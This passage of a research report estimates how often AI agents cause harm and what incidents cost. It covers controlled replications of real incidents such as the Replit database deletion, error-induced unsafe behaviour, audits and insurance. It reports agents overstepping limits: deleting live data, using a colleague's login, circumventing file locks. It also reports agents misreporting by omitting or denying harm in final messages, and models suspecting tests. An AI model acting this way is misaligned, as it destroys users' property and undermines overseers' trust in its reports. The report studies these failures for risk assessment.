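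### Agents outside programming

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for agents that deal with customers, handle money or manage someone's files and mail. OpenAI also replays ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But that prediction concerns what the model tells people rather than damage to their property. OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated offices deliberately contain many traps, so they can't show how often agents cause damage in everyday use either.

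The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes how the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

Borrowing the rate from coding would be risky, because programmers have unusually good ways of undoing mistakes. The figures from Tang and colleagues show how much this matters. They recorded where each of the 1,372 cases of damage occurred, and from their percentages one can work out how many in each place were hard to reverse:

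| Where the damage occurred | Cases | Hard to reverse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code the agent was working on | 1,040 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Other parts of the project | 254 | 4 | 1.6% |
| The computer's settings and environment | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| External systems | 49 | 5 | 10.2% |

Damage to external systems was about 100 times as likely to be hard to reverse as damage to code. The 10% figure rests on five cases, so it could be well off, but it makes sense that external damage is harder to reverse. A developer can restore yesterday's version of a file but can't unsend an e-mail, and can recover a mistaken payment only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. An agent that sends invoices or answers customers works mostly in external systems, so even if it made mistakes no more often than a coding agent, far more of them would be hard to reverse.

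## What do controlled tests show about agents that fail without an attacker?

Controlled tests can measure how well an agent copes with a hazard because researchers set up the hazard themselves. Logs of everyday work can't separate this from how often the agent meets a hazard. When one team rebuilt real incidents, five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% when the hazard was removed. The 18% to 33% rates are hundreds of times higher than the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in everyday coding sessions, probably mainly because few everyday sessions contain such a hazard.

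### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and the project was under a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Public accounts blame the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site.

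In their ROGUE-AI project, Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this explanation by building two versions of the situation. In both, the agent works offline on invented data, under standing instructions that declare a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. In the version with the hazard, the test suite runs on the live database and wipes records there. The matched control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

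After each session, a program checks whether the records are still there. It doesn't use the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. Across the whole experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them.

The effect of the hazard is the difference between the two copies:

**effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it**

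The subtraction cancels out cases where an agent does the same harm for a reason unrelated to the hazard, because those cases would occur about equally often in both copies.

In the Replit test, the models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. A shared database can therefore be enough to cause such a deletion, although other factors may have contributed to the original one. Results varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, left the records alone in all 66 of its sessions.

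### Results for 96 real incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents in this way, mostly with the help of language models. Each of five models ran at least three times in each copy. These are the shares of sessions with the hazard in which the models did harm:

| Model | All 108 replications | No attacker (48) | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection (43) |
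|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in one of 549 control sessions, a difference of 17.7 percentage points.

All five models did harm more often without an attacker (20% to 31% of sessions) than when following untrusted instructions, though for DeepSeek the difference was only one percentage point. They did harm even more often, in 49% to 73% of sessions, when an attacker had supplied a malicious tool or add-on.

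The experiment reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes harm by older and weaker models, and harm in replications that the researchers revised after the main runs. In the main runs, at least one of the five models did harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Some of the other replications involve mistakes that current models no longer seem to make. For example, a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000 recurred only with a small older model.

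Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63 replications. The comparison leaves out 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 more affected by a set-up error. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5.5 is 9% to 18%, so it may be no better than the best of the five.

### Why the hazard matters more than the model

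The averages combine replications in which almost every agent did harm with others in which none did. In 18 replications every model did harm at least once, in 51 no model did, and in the other 39 some models did and others didn't. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%.

Repeated runs show the same pattern. In one replication, where a clean-up script reached into the user's home folder, GPT-5.6 Luna caused harm in all 30 sessions. In another, where confusing two units could lead the agent to send far too much money, it never made that mistake in 60 sessions. An average of 18% therefore poorly predicts how often either trap causes harm.

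Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step in each and had the same model choose again several times. The harmful choice was a rare slip in only 14 of them. Two companies that use the same model and face the same hazard are therefore likely to have the same accident.

Every hazard in the experiment comes from a published incident or a demonstrated attack, so each had already made at least one agent fail. Hazards that agents usually notice are less likely to be reported. The average harm rate is therefore probably higher than it would be for hazards picked at random from real workplaces.

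The researchers also ran ten of the destructive replications in finished products, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each product did harm in three of 30 sessions. All six harmful sessions were in the same replication, where cloud storage had replaced the user's documents with placeholder files, and the agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. In the Replit replication, both products stopped and asked for permission. This is encouraging, but it is based on three sessions per product.

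To check the replications, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original versions. The average rate of harm barely changed, at 11 of 30 sessions compared with 11 of 33. But for only six of the 11 incidents did the old and new versions give the same result on whether the incident recurred, so the results for individual incidents are much less reliable than the average.

### Warnings that name the consequence

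The agents hardly ever recognised the danger. The researchers examined 164 harmful sessions by two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard, but it never mentioned the hazard before acting.

To find out what would have helped, they changed one element at a time in the replications where each model had failed most often:

| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
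|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note of the hazard without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note of the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

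The effective note in the Replit replication was a warning that running the tests deletes the production database. A neutral note of the same length had almost no effect, so the warning worked because of its content rather than the interruption.

But people can only warn about hazards they know of, and a company that knows its tests run on the live database would do better to separate the two than to write a warning. The finding is more useful to toolmakers. A hosting company, for example, knows that its delete command is permanent and can say so in the text an agent reads before using the command.

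Some models took the harmful step even when a warning came immediately before it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did in 15 of 49.

Asking for confirmation worked better. When a simulated user had to approve risky actions, none of the five models did harm in 27 sessions each. However, the simulated user approved only what the task called for, while real people often approve requests without reading them. Four of the models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence, but GPT-5.6 Luna completed a smaller share (7 of 27, compared with 94 of 234).

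### Unsafe behaviour after ordinary errors

Most agents encounter errors far more often than a test suite connected to a live database. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) introduced seven ordinary faults, such as a missing file, a web page that no longer exists or a file the agent has no permission to read. They ran several agent products with nine models, most often GPT-5. Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The 406 successful runs without a fault contained only one such behaviour.

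The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. They omitted unsafe actions 41% of the time even when the actions had succeeded. Under-reporting may be less common when nothing blocks the work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared what 14 coding agents did on small programming tasks with what they reported, checking for false claims about tests, unmentioned destructive commands and edits with almost no explanation. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, but most agents never did.

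Jha and colleagues count an unsafe behaviour even if the agent only planned it or tried and failed, so the 64.9% is not a harm rate. Based on their figures for GPT-5, agents carried out roughly 45% to 70% of the unsafe behaviours they planned, depending on the product.

Many of the completed actions hurt nobody either. Searching folders unrelated to the task is concerning, but the owner may lose nothing. Some agents e-mailed strangers to ask for a missing file, which would annoy real people, but these messages went to a simulated mail tool. "Medium severity" means an action carried more than a negligible risk, so most of these behaviours are closer to near misses than to incidents.

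One run had real consequences while the researchers were setting up the study. An agent couldn't find a text file on another researcher's website, so it collected every text file from that person's public code. One file contained safety-test questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university administration and campus security eventually became involved.

The 64.9% figure also depends on which faults the researchers chose. More than half of the GPT-5 runs with a fault involved a missing web page. When a page loaded but lacked the requested details, the agents showed only four unsafe behaviours of medium or high severity in 72 runs. The overall percentage could be much lower with a different mix of faults.

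Newer models may respond better to obstacles. OpenAI tested what its models do after a warning or an access error in mostly low-stakes office tasks. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

### Continuing real sessions

Tests like these have to invent a workplace, and a model may notice that it is artificial. Lim and Neo instead start from real coding sessions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). They cut a session partway through, and a second model then plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's commands. The second model steers the session towards a situation where the agent might overreach.

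The test covered 100 sessions, three scenarios and three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro), for 900 audits in all. Another model scored each audit for overreach on a scale of 1 to 10. The average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53, and about seven in ten audits got the lowest score.

In the scenario closest to the PocketOS case, the agent had to submit code, its own login failed, and a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, depending on the model. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the code under the colleague's name. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

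These figures probably understate how often an agent uses such a credential once it has found one, because in some audits the agent never did anything that would have revealed the colleague's login. If that was true of half the audits, for example, the rate among the rest would be 2% to 12%.

In one of the other two scenarios, the user only asked questions, but the agents edited files anyway in 6 to 31 of 100 audits. In the other, a file was locked, and the agents tried to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of 100. An agent could mistake the lock for a technical fault, so Lim and Neo repeated that scenario with a written rule against changing protected files. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get past the lock, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 audits.

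A written rule was much more effective here than in ROGUE-AI, probably because the agent could see that its next step would break the rule. Rules help less when an agent doesn't understand what its action will do. In the Replit replication, for example, an agent may accept the code freeze and still run the tests because it doesn't realise that they change live data.

### Tests that search for failures

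Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, gave agents 10,000 harmless coding tasks and found overeager actions in 19.51% of them. The rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across 20 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that carries out the model's commands. The framework explained 56% of the variation and the model 21%. The model GLM-5, for example, overreached in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands, an open-source framework. The small share that ROGUE-AI attributes to models doesn't contradict this, because its main runs all used one framework.

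SNARE is designed to find failures, so it runs more of the scenarios that have already produced them and adds pressure to the user's request or the files. On the 12 combinations that both tests cover, SNARE found a failure rate of 22.1%, compared with 9.8% in an earlier test with a fixed set of prompts, though a few model versions and settings differed. SNARE also counts it as a failure when an agent adds or removes a file without being asked, even if the user would have welcomed the change. Qu and colleagues therefore call their results elicitation rates and warn against treating them as estimates of how common such behaviour is.

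OpenAI tests something narrower, whether a model can finish a task without overwriting changes that the user has made. The testers plant those changes where the model is likely to run into them. OpenAI reported these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
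| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's score as slightly below its predecessor's, but the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, a relative increase of about 40%. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. The last column shows that avoidance alone is a poor measure, because a model can avoid overwriting anything by failing to do the job.

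The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from a different test, which used deliberately confusing tasks in simulated office software. OpenAI found destructive actions in 0.0% of Astra's runs and 2.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rates for all unwanted outcomes combined were 3.4% and 18.8%. Unauthorised transactions were the most common problem for both models, at 6.8% for Astra and 38.0% for Sol in the tasks that tested for them.

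By default, OpenAI also gives its models a policy on when to ask for confirmation. With that policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions in this test also fell to 0.0%. Yet GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July while running as a coding agent with full access to their computers. The office test doesn't cover that situation, so a score of zero is very weak evidence that the model is safe for coding users.

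### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested can become careful, but OpenAI points out that it can also become reckless, because it may believe that nothing around it is real. Tests can therefore understate or overstate how often agents fail.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that 41% to 51% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, included a suspicion that it was being tested, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence either way.

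Audits that continue real sessions seem harder for models to tell from real use. Models voiced possible suspicion in five of Lim and Neo's 900 audits, compared with one of 100 untouched real sessions. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the audit 42% of the time. It chose the sessions the audits came from 43% of the time, and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. This comparison used only ten source sessions.

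Recognition of famous accidents from training data can't explain much of the result. When Wang, Alam and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108.

### From test results to everyday risk

All of these tests estimate a conditional rate, the chance of harm or overreach in a particular situation, and not the field rate in ordinary work. For the ordinary faults in *Agent Meltdowns*, getting from one to the other takes two further figures:

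**harm rate = share of sessions with a fault × share of those with unsafe behaviour × share of the unsafe sessions that end in harm**

The experiment measures only the middle term. The first term depends on people's computers and networks, and the last depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone steps in.

ROGUE-AI measures harm directly, so estimating everyday harm from its results requires only the frequency of hazards. A rough figure can be worked out from Tang and colleagues, who found hard-to-reverse damage about once in 1,900 everyday coding sessions. If everyday hazards led agents to cause harm as often as ROGUE-AI's did without an attacker, in 20% to 31% of cases, roughly one session in 380 to 590 would contain such a hazard.

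This is only an illustration, because the everyday sessions involved other models and developers were watching. Some of the harm in ROGUE-AI would also be easy to reverse. If a typical hazard leads an agent to cause harm only 2% of the time, such hazards would have to be present in about one session in 40 to produce the same damage.

A company can measure some of this itself, for example by counting how many of its projects run tests against a live database and how many keep a powerful credential where an agent can read it. Those counts would be more useful for estimating its own risk than greater precision in a model's test score.

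## How much do these incidents cost, and how large can the worst ones be?

Survey estimates of the average cost of a security incident range from about $750,000 to $5 million. Most incidents cost less than the average because a few very large losses raise it. Mistakes by ordinary automated systems have cost single companies close to $500 million. Recorded losses from AI agents are far smaller, and hardly any are verified.

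### How researchers estimate a cost

Because the full cost of a data breach isn't recorded in one place, researchers list the activities that follow a breach and ask staff what each one cost. IBM's 2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report used four groups: finding and investigating the breach, notifying customers and regulators, helping victims and paying fines, and lost business, which covers downtime and customers who leave.

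Some of these costs are billed, such as forensic experts' fees. Others are closer to guesses, since nobody can count the customers who would otherwise have stayed. Interviewees also marked each amount on a number line instead of giving a figure, which protects confidentiality but makes the results less precise. In the 2026 edition, IBM attributes 63% of the cost to lost business, detection and escalation combined, so the total depends heavily on such estimates.

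The Ponemon Institute calculates the cost of insider incidents in a similar way, from monitoring and investigation through to repair. Containing an incident costs $247,587 on average, about a third of the total cost of an incident caused by negligence.

An agent's mistake can produce a very different mix of costs from a data breach. If it deletes a database and nothing leaks, there may be nobody to notify, but the company still has to pay for downtime and rebuilding. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* says the average breach in IBM's data took 247 days to find and contain, and those that took more than 200 days cost $5.65 million, against $4.32 million for the rest. By contrast, PocketOS's customers noticed the deletion the next morning.

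### Why IBM's average is almost seven times Ponemon's

IBM estimates that the average breach cost a record $4.99 million in 2026. Ponemon Institute estimates that the average incident caused by negligence costs $747,107. Ponemon collects the data for both studies.

The gap exists mainly because IBM studies larger incidents. Its 2025 report included only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records. Ponemon's insider survey defines an incident much more broadly, so its average could include a spreadsheet of 200 names sent to the wrong address, which would be too small for IBM's.

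The causes also differ. Malicious attacks make up 55% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 study, according to Claims Journal (2026). But in Ponemon's survey, the cause makes little difference to the average cost. Incidents with malicious insiders cost $742,125 on average, about $5,000 less than negligent ones, and credential thefts cost $842,462. Sabotage presumably does more damage than carelessness, so these figures probably reflect mostly the work of responding, which is much the same whatever the cause.

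Neither average is a good guide to the worst case. IBM deliberately excludes the largest breaches and warns against using its cost per record to estimate the cost of breaches involving millions of records. It also says that margins of error can't be applied to its results, because it doesn't sample organisations at random.

### Typical losses and rare ones

Sophos asked 510 organisations that had been damaged by an identity attack to estimate the cost of putting right the worst one. The mean was $1.64 million and the median was $750,000, so at least half of the estimates were less than half the mean.

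A few large losses can greatly change such a mean. Organisations with 251 to 500 employees reported a mean of $1.98 million, while those with 501 to 1,000 reported $1.01 million. Damage probably doesn't halve as a firm grows. Each group had roughly a hundred organisations, so a handful of very expensive attacks would be enough to explain the difference.

The same problem affects Sophos's finding about non-human identities, such as the keys and service accounts that agents use. Sophos writes that compromised non-human identities "radically escalate" the cost of an attack, but its figures show an increase of 9%, to $1.78 million. That increase is based on 207 organisations, and losses vary so much that chance could easily produce it.

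The mean and median also allow a rough estimate of rare losses. A common model for lopsided costs is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If σ is the spread of that curve, then

**mean ÷ median = exp(σ² ÷ 2)**

**1-in-100 loss = median × exp(2.33 × σ)**

The first ratio is 2.19 for Sophos's figures, so σ is about 1.25. The second formula then implies that one damaging attack in a hundred would cost more than about $13.8 million. About a tenth of the organisations surveyed had a damaging attack in the year, so about one organisation in a thousand would suffer a loss that large each year.

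The lognormal shape is an assumption, and it fits only roughly. Under it, 81% of the losses would be $250,000 or more, whereas Sophos found 73%. The median is also probably inexact. Every median Sophos reports is either $375,000 or $750,000, the midpoints of two bands in its cost chart, so respondents probably chose a band instead of giving a figure. If so, the true median could be anywhere between $500,000 and $1 million. If the mean stays the same, the 1-in-100 loss would be $18 million with a median of $500,000 and $10 million with a median of $1 million.

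The shape of the tail matters much more for rarer losses. Suppose the cheapest 90% of attacks follow the lognormal curve, but the rest follow a power law in which every tenfold drop in probability makes the loss 4.6 times as large:

| Chance that a damaging attack costs more | Lognormal | Power law in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| 1 in 100 | $13.8 million | $17 million |
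| 1 in 1,000 | $36 million | $80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $78 million | $370 million |

The two models give nearly the same 1-in-100 loss, but their 1-in-10,000 losses differ almost fivefold. Sophos's data can't show which model is more accurate. If losses followed the power law, the true mean would be $1.96 million. But Sophos's chart stops at $15 million, and if respondents couldn't choose a higher amount, the survey would show a mean of about $1.6 million, very close to what Sophos reports. Also, only about five of the 510 losses would exceed the 1-in-100 level, far too few to show the shape of the tail.

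### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Accidents with conventional software show that small mistakes can cause very large losses. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, gives the fullest official account in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to this function when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the setting that turned on the old function, but a technician forgot to copy the new software to one of the eight servers.

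When the market opened, the new software's switch turned on the old function on that server. The function no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when it went over. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits. If the loss grew steadily, it grew by about $10 million a minute, so an automatic stop after one minute would have prevented almost all of it.

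### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. More than 8 million of them crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a component that expected 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. In tests and earlier updates, the rule for the 21st piece was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look for it. The July update contained a specific rule for the 21st piece. The program tried to read the missing piece from memory, and Windows crashed. Releasing the update in stages would have let CrowdStrike stop after the first crashes, and it has since introduced staged releases.

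CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't estimate customers' losses, but Delta Air Lines (2024) estimated its own. The airline cancelled 7,000 flights in five days. It lost $380 million in revenue, mostly through refunds and compensation, and spent another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews. It saved $50 million on fuel, so its net loss was about $500 million.

Estimates for the whole economy are much weaker. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) appeared five days after the outage, and Parametrix sells insurance against outages. Its average of $44 million per Fortune 500 company fits the $5.4 billion total only if it covers about 120 affected companies, because the total spread over all 500 would be about $11 million each. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives an estimate of $860 million in total for airlines, and Delta alone would account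 for more than half of that.

A loss the size of Knight's would occur once in 7 million damaging attacks under the lognormal model from Sophos's data, and once in 14,000 under the power law. The comparison is loose, because a large stockbroker has far more money at stake than most of the organisations Sophos surveyed, and Knight's loss wasn't an attack. But it is still a good reason not to trust a lognormal estimate far beyond the data.

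Neither accident involved an AI agent, but both are relevant because an agent with broad access can also repeat a mistake faster than people notice it. The possible loss depends on what the agent's account can reach and how soon something stops it. The CrowdStrike accident also shows the danger of common-mode failure, in which one fault hits many organisations at once. These two accidents can't be used to estimate how likely such losses are, because they are famous for being so bad.

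### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The course site DataTalks.Club lost its live systems on 26 February 2026. The site's founder, Grigorev, writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed both sites with one Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

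Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has already built. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied an archive containing the old state file from the old computer, so that the agent could compare the two sets of systems. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course site. When the agent ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in the file, it deleted the database, the servers and the automatic backups.

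AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. The only cost he reports is a better support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. He gives no amount for that bill, the working time he lost or the day his students went without the site.

As with PocketOS, the final loss depended on whether the hosting company happened to have another copy. Grigorev writes that without that copy, the data for older courses would have been permanently lost. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and for not fully testing his backups.

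### Amazon's disputed outages

The *Financial Times* reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. Its sources were four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. They said Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

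Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access rights, and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. By its account, the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon doesn't describe what Kiro did. A role with too much access and a bad decision by an agent could both have contributed, as at PocketOS. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

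The second dispute concerns Amazon's shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out. An internal document at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody removed that reference before the staff meeting about the incidents.

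Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is right, the case isn't strictly an agent error, because a person took the harmful action.

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million errors from an outage on 2 March. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a post that quotes Business Insider, adds that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a main contributor. Neither report gives the loss in money. Customers may have placed many of the orders again later, so multiplying 120,000 by the average order price could overstate the loss.

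### A mistaken payment worth $40,000 or $442,000

In February 2026, a user of X asked a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde for four SOL, a cryptocurrency, and it sent him about 52 million LOBSTAR tokens by mistake. This was probably the transfer that Wang, Alam and colleagues later recreated for their tests.

The AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent more than 50 million LOBSTAR tokens to another wallet. Whale Alert valued them at about $442,000 in *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Sikder gave a value of about $250,000 in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026), and said the bot sent 1,000 times the intended number. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. According to ForkLog, strangers had given the bot the tokens, so its owner had paid nothing for them.

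Public blockchain records can confirm how many tokens moved, but not what the mistake cost. Even so, this case has better evidence of its cost than most. DataTalks.Club has published only a percentage, and neither PocketOS nor Amazon has published a total. The smaller sums, such as the $2,400 cloud bill in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, mostly come from users' complaints. None of these cases has an official finding like the SEC's or a figure in a company's financial results like Delta's. So the lack of large verified losses doesn't show that agents' accidents are cheap.

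### What insurers pay for

The CrowdStrike outage is useful evidence on insurance because no attacker caused it. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured. These are early forecasts, not records of claims paid, and the firms that made them earn money from insurance, so they could benefit if reports of large uninsured losses led companies to buy more cover.

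Parametrix says the insured share is low because companies pay the first part of any loss themselves and policies stop paying above a limit. For example, a hypothetical policy that pays up to $10 million after the first $1 million would pay nothing toward Sophos's median loss of $750,000. It would pay $10 million of a $13.8 million loss, and the same amount toward a loss like Delta's, where it would cover only 2%.

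Insurers' claims data are also a limited guide to the cost of incidents involving agents, because small losses rarely lead to a claim and policy limits cap the payouts for the largest ones. The average claim could therefore be far from both the typical loss and the worst one.

Insurers have also begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, so many of them wouldn't have paid for a deleted database even without the exclusion. The Canadian company Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. This cover pays when someone sues a business because its AI tool performed badly, but not when a company's agent deletes the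 company's own files. Decisions to exclude AI or sell cover for it are weak evidence about the size of the risk, since an insurer may exclude a risk simply because it can't yet price it.

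## How can incident data about people be used to estimate the risk from agents?

Incident data about people can give a first estimate of the risk from agents in work where nobody has yet counted agents' mistakes, such as invoicing or customer service. For coding agents, the session logs are already a better starting point. Human data are most useful for estimating how often hazards arise in a workplace, and least useful for estimating how an agent responds to them.

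### From a human record to a first estimate

Suppose a company wants to know how often an agent that sends invoices will send one to the wrong customer. It needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the agent's work to base an estimate on. The company's own accounts clerks, who use the same software and customer list, are a much better reference class than negligent employees in general, most of whom do quite different work.

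The company also needs to use the same unit of exposure for the clerks and the agent. Clerks' work is usually measured in hours and an agent's in sessions, but both send invoices, so the company can count mistakes per 10,000 invoices. It should compare only mistakes of the same severity, such as invoices that reached a stranger rather than those that the software rejected.

Suppose a company's records show that its clerks misdirected 12 of 40,000 invoices, or 3 per 10,000. If an audit finds that clerks record only 60% of these mistakes, the true number is about 20, or 5 per 10,000. An agent that sends 100,000 invoices a year would then misdirect about 50, if it makes this mistake at the same rate as the clerks. Nobody knows at the start whether it will, so the company should replace the clerks' data with the agent's own as the agent's record grows.

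Public data rarely allow all of these steps, mostly because they lack figures on use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimates exposure from separate sources. For voice-clone fraud, it suggests combining a census with survey data on how many people scammers reach. An organisation can similarly estimate its agents' exposure from the number of users and the number of sessions each one runs.

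### Hazards, harm and recovery

Splitting the harm rate into three factors shows where human data can help:

**harm rate = rate of meeting hazards × chance of harm given a hazard × chance that it is neither caught nor undone**

If an agent meets a hazard in 20 of every 10,000 sessions and makes a mistake in 5 of those 20, and people catch or reverse 4 of the 5 mistakes, then 1 session in 10,000 ends in lasting harm.

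The first factor describes the workplace, so accidents caused by people help us estimate it. If two new engineers have wiped the live database by running the tests, an agent faces the same hazard. The second factor describes the agent's behaviour, which only tests of agents or logs of their actions can measure. The third depends partly on backups, which work the same whether a person or an agent made the mistake, and partly on whether a person is watching.

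*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) makes a similar split for agents that exceed their authority, multiplying the chance that an agent attempts a forbidden action by the chance that its environment lets the action succeed. In 20 of the 22 published incidents Bouke examined, the environment let the forbidden action take effect. Blocked attempts seldom become published incidents, so the true share of attempts that succeed is probably much lower. Bouke also warns that the two factors aren't fully separate, because what an agent attempts depends on what its environment offers. The three factors used here aren't fully separate either, for the same reason.

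The third factor is easy to get wrong. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that a person and an AI system working together fail only when both miss the same hazard. Suppose an agent misses 25% of hazards and a reviewer misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2.5% of hazards get past both. But if the reviewer misses only hazards that the agent has also missed, 10% get past both, four times as many. A script with a misleading name could well fool both. Estimating the risk therefore requires some idea of how often reviewers and agents miss the same hazards, as well as human data on how often reviewers overlook things.

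### A yearly estimate for 100 developers

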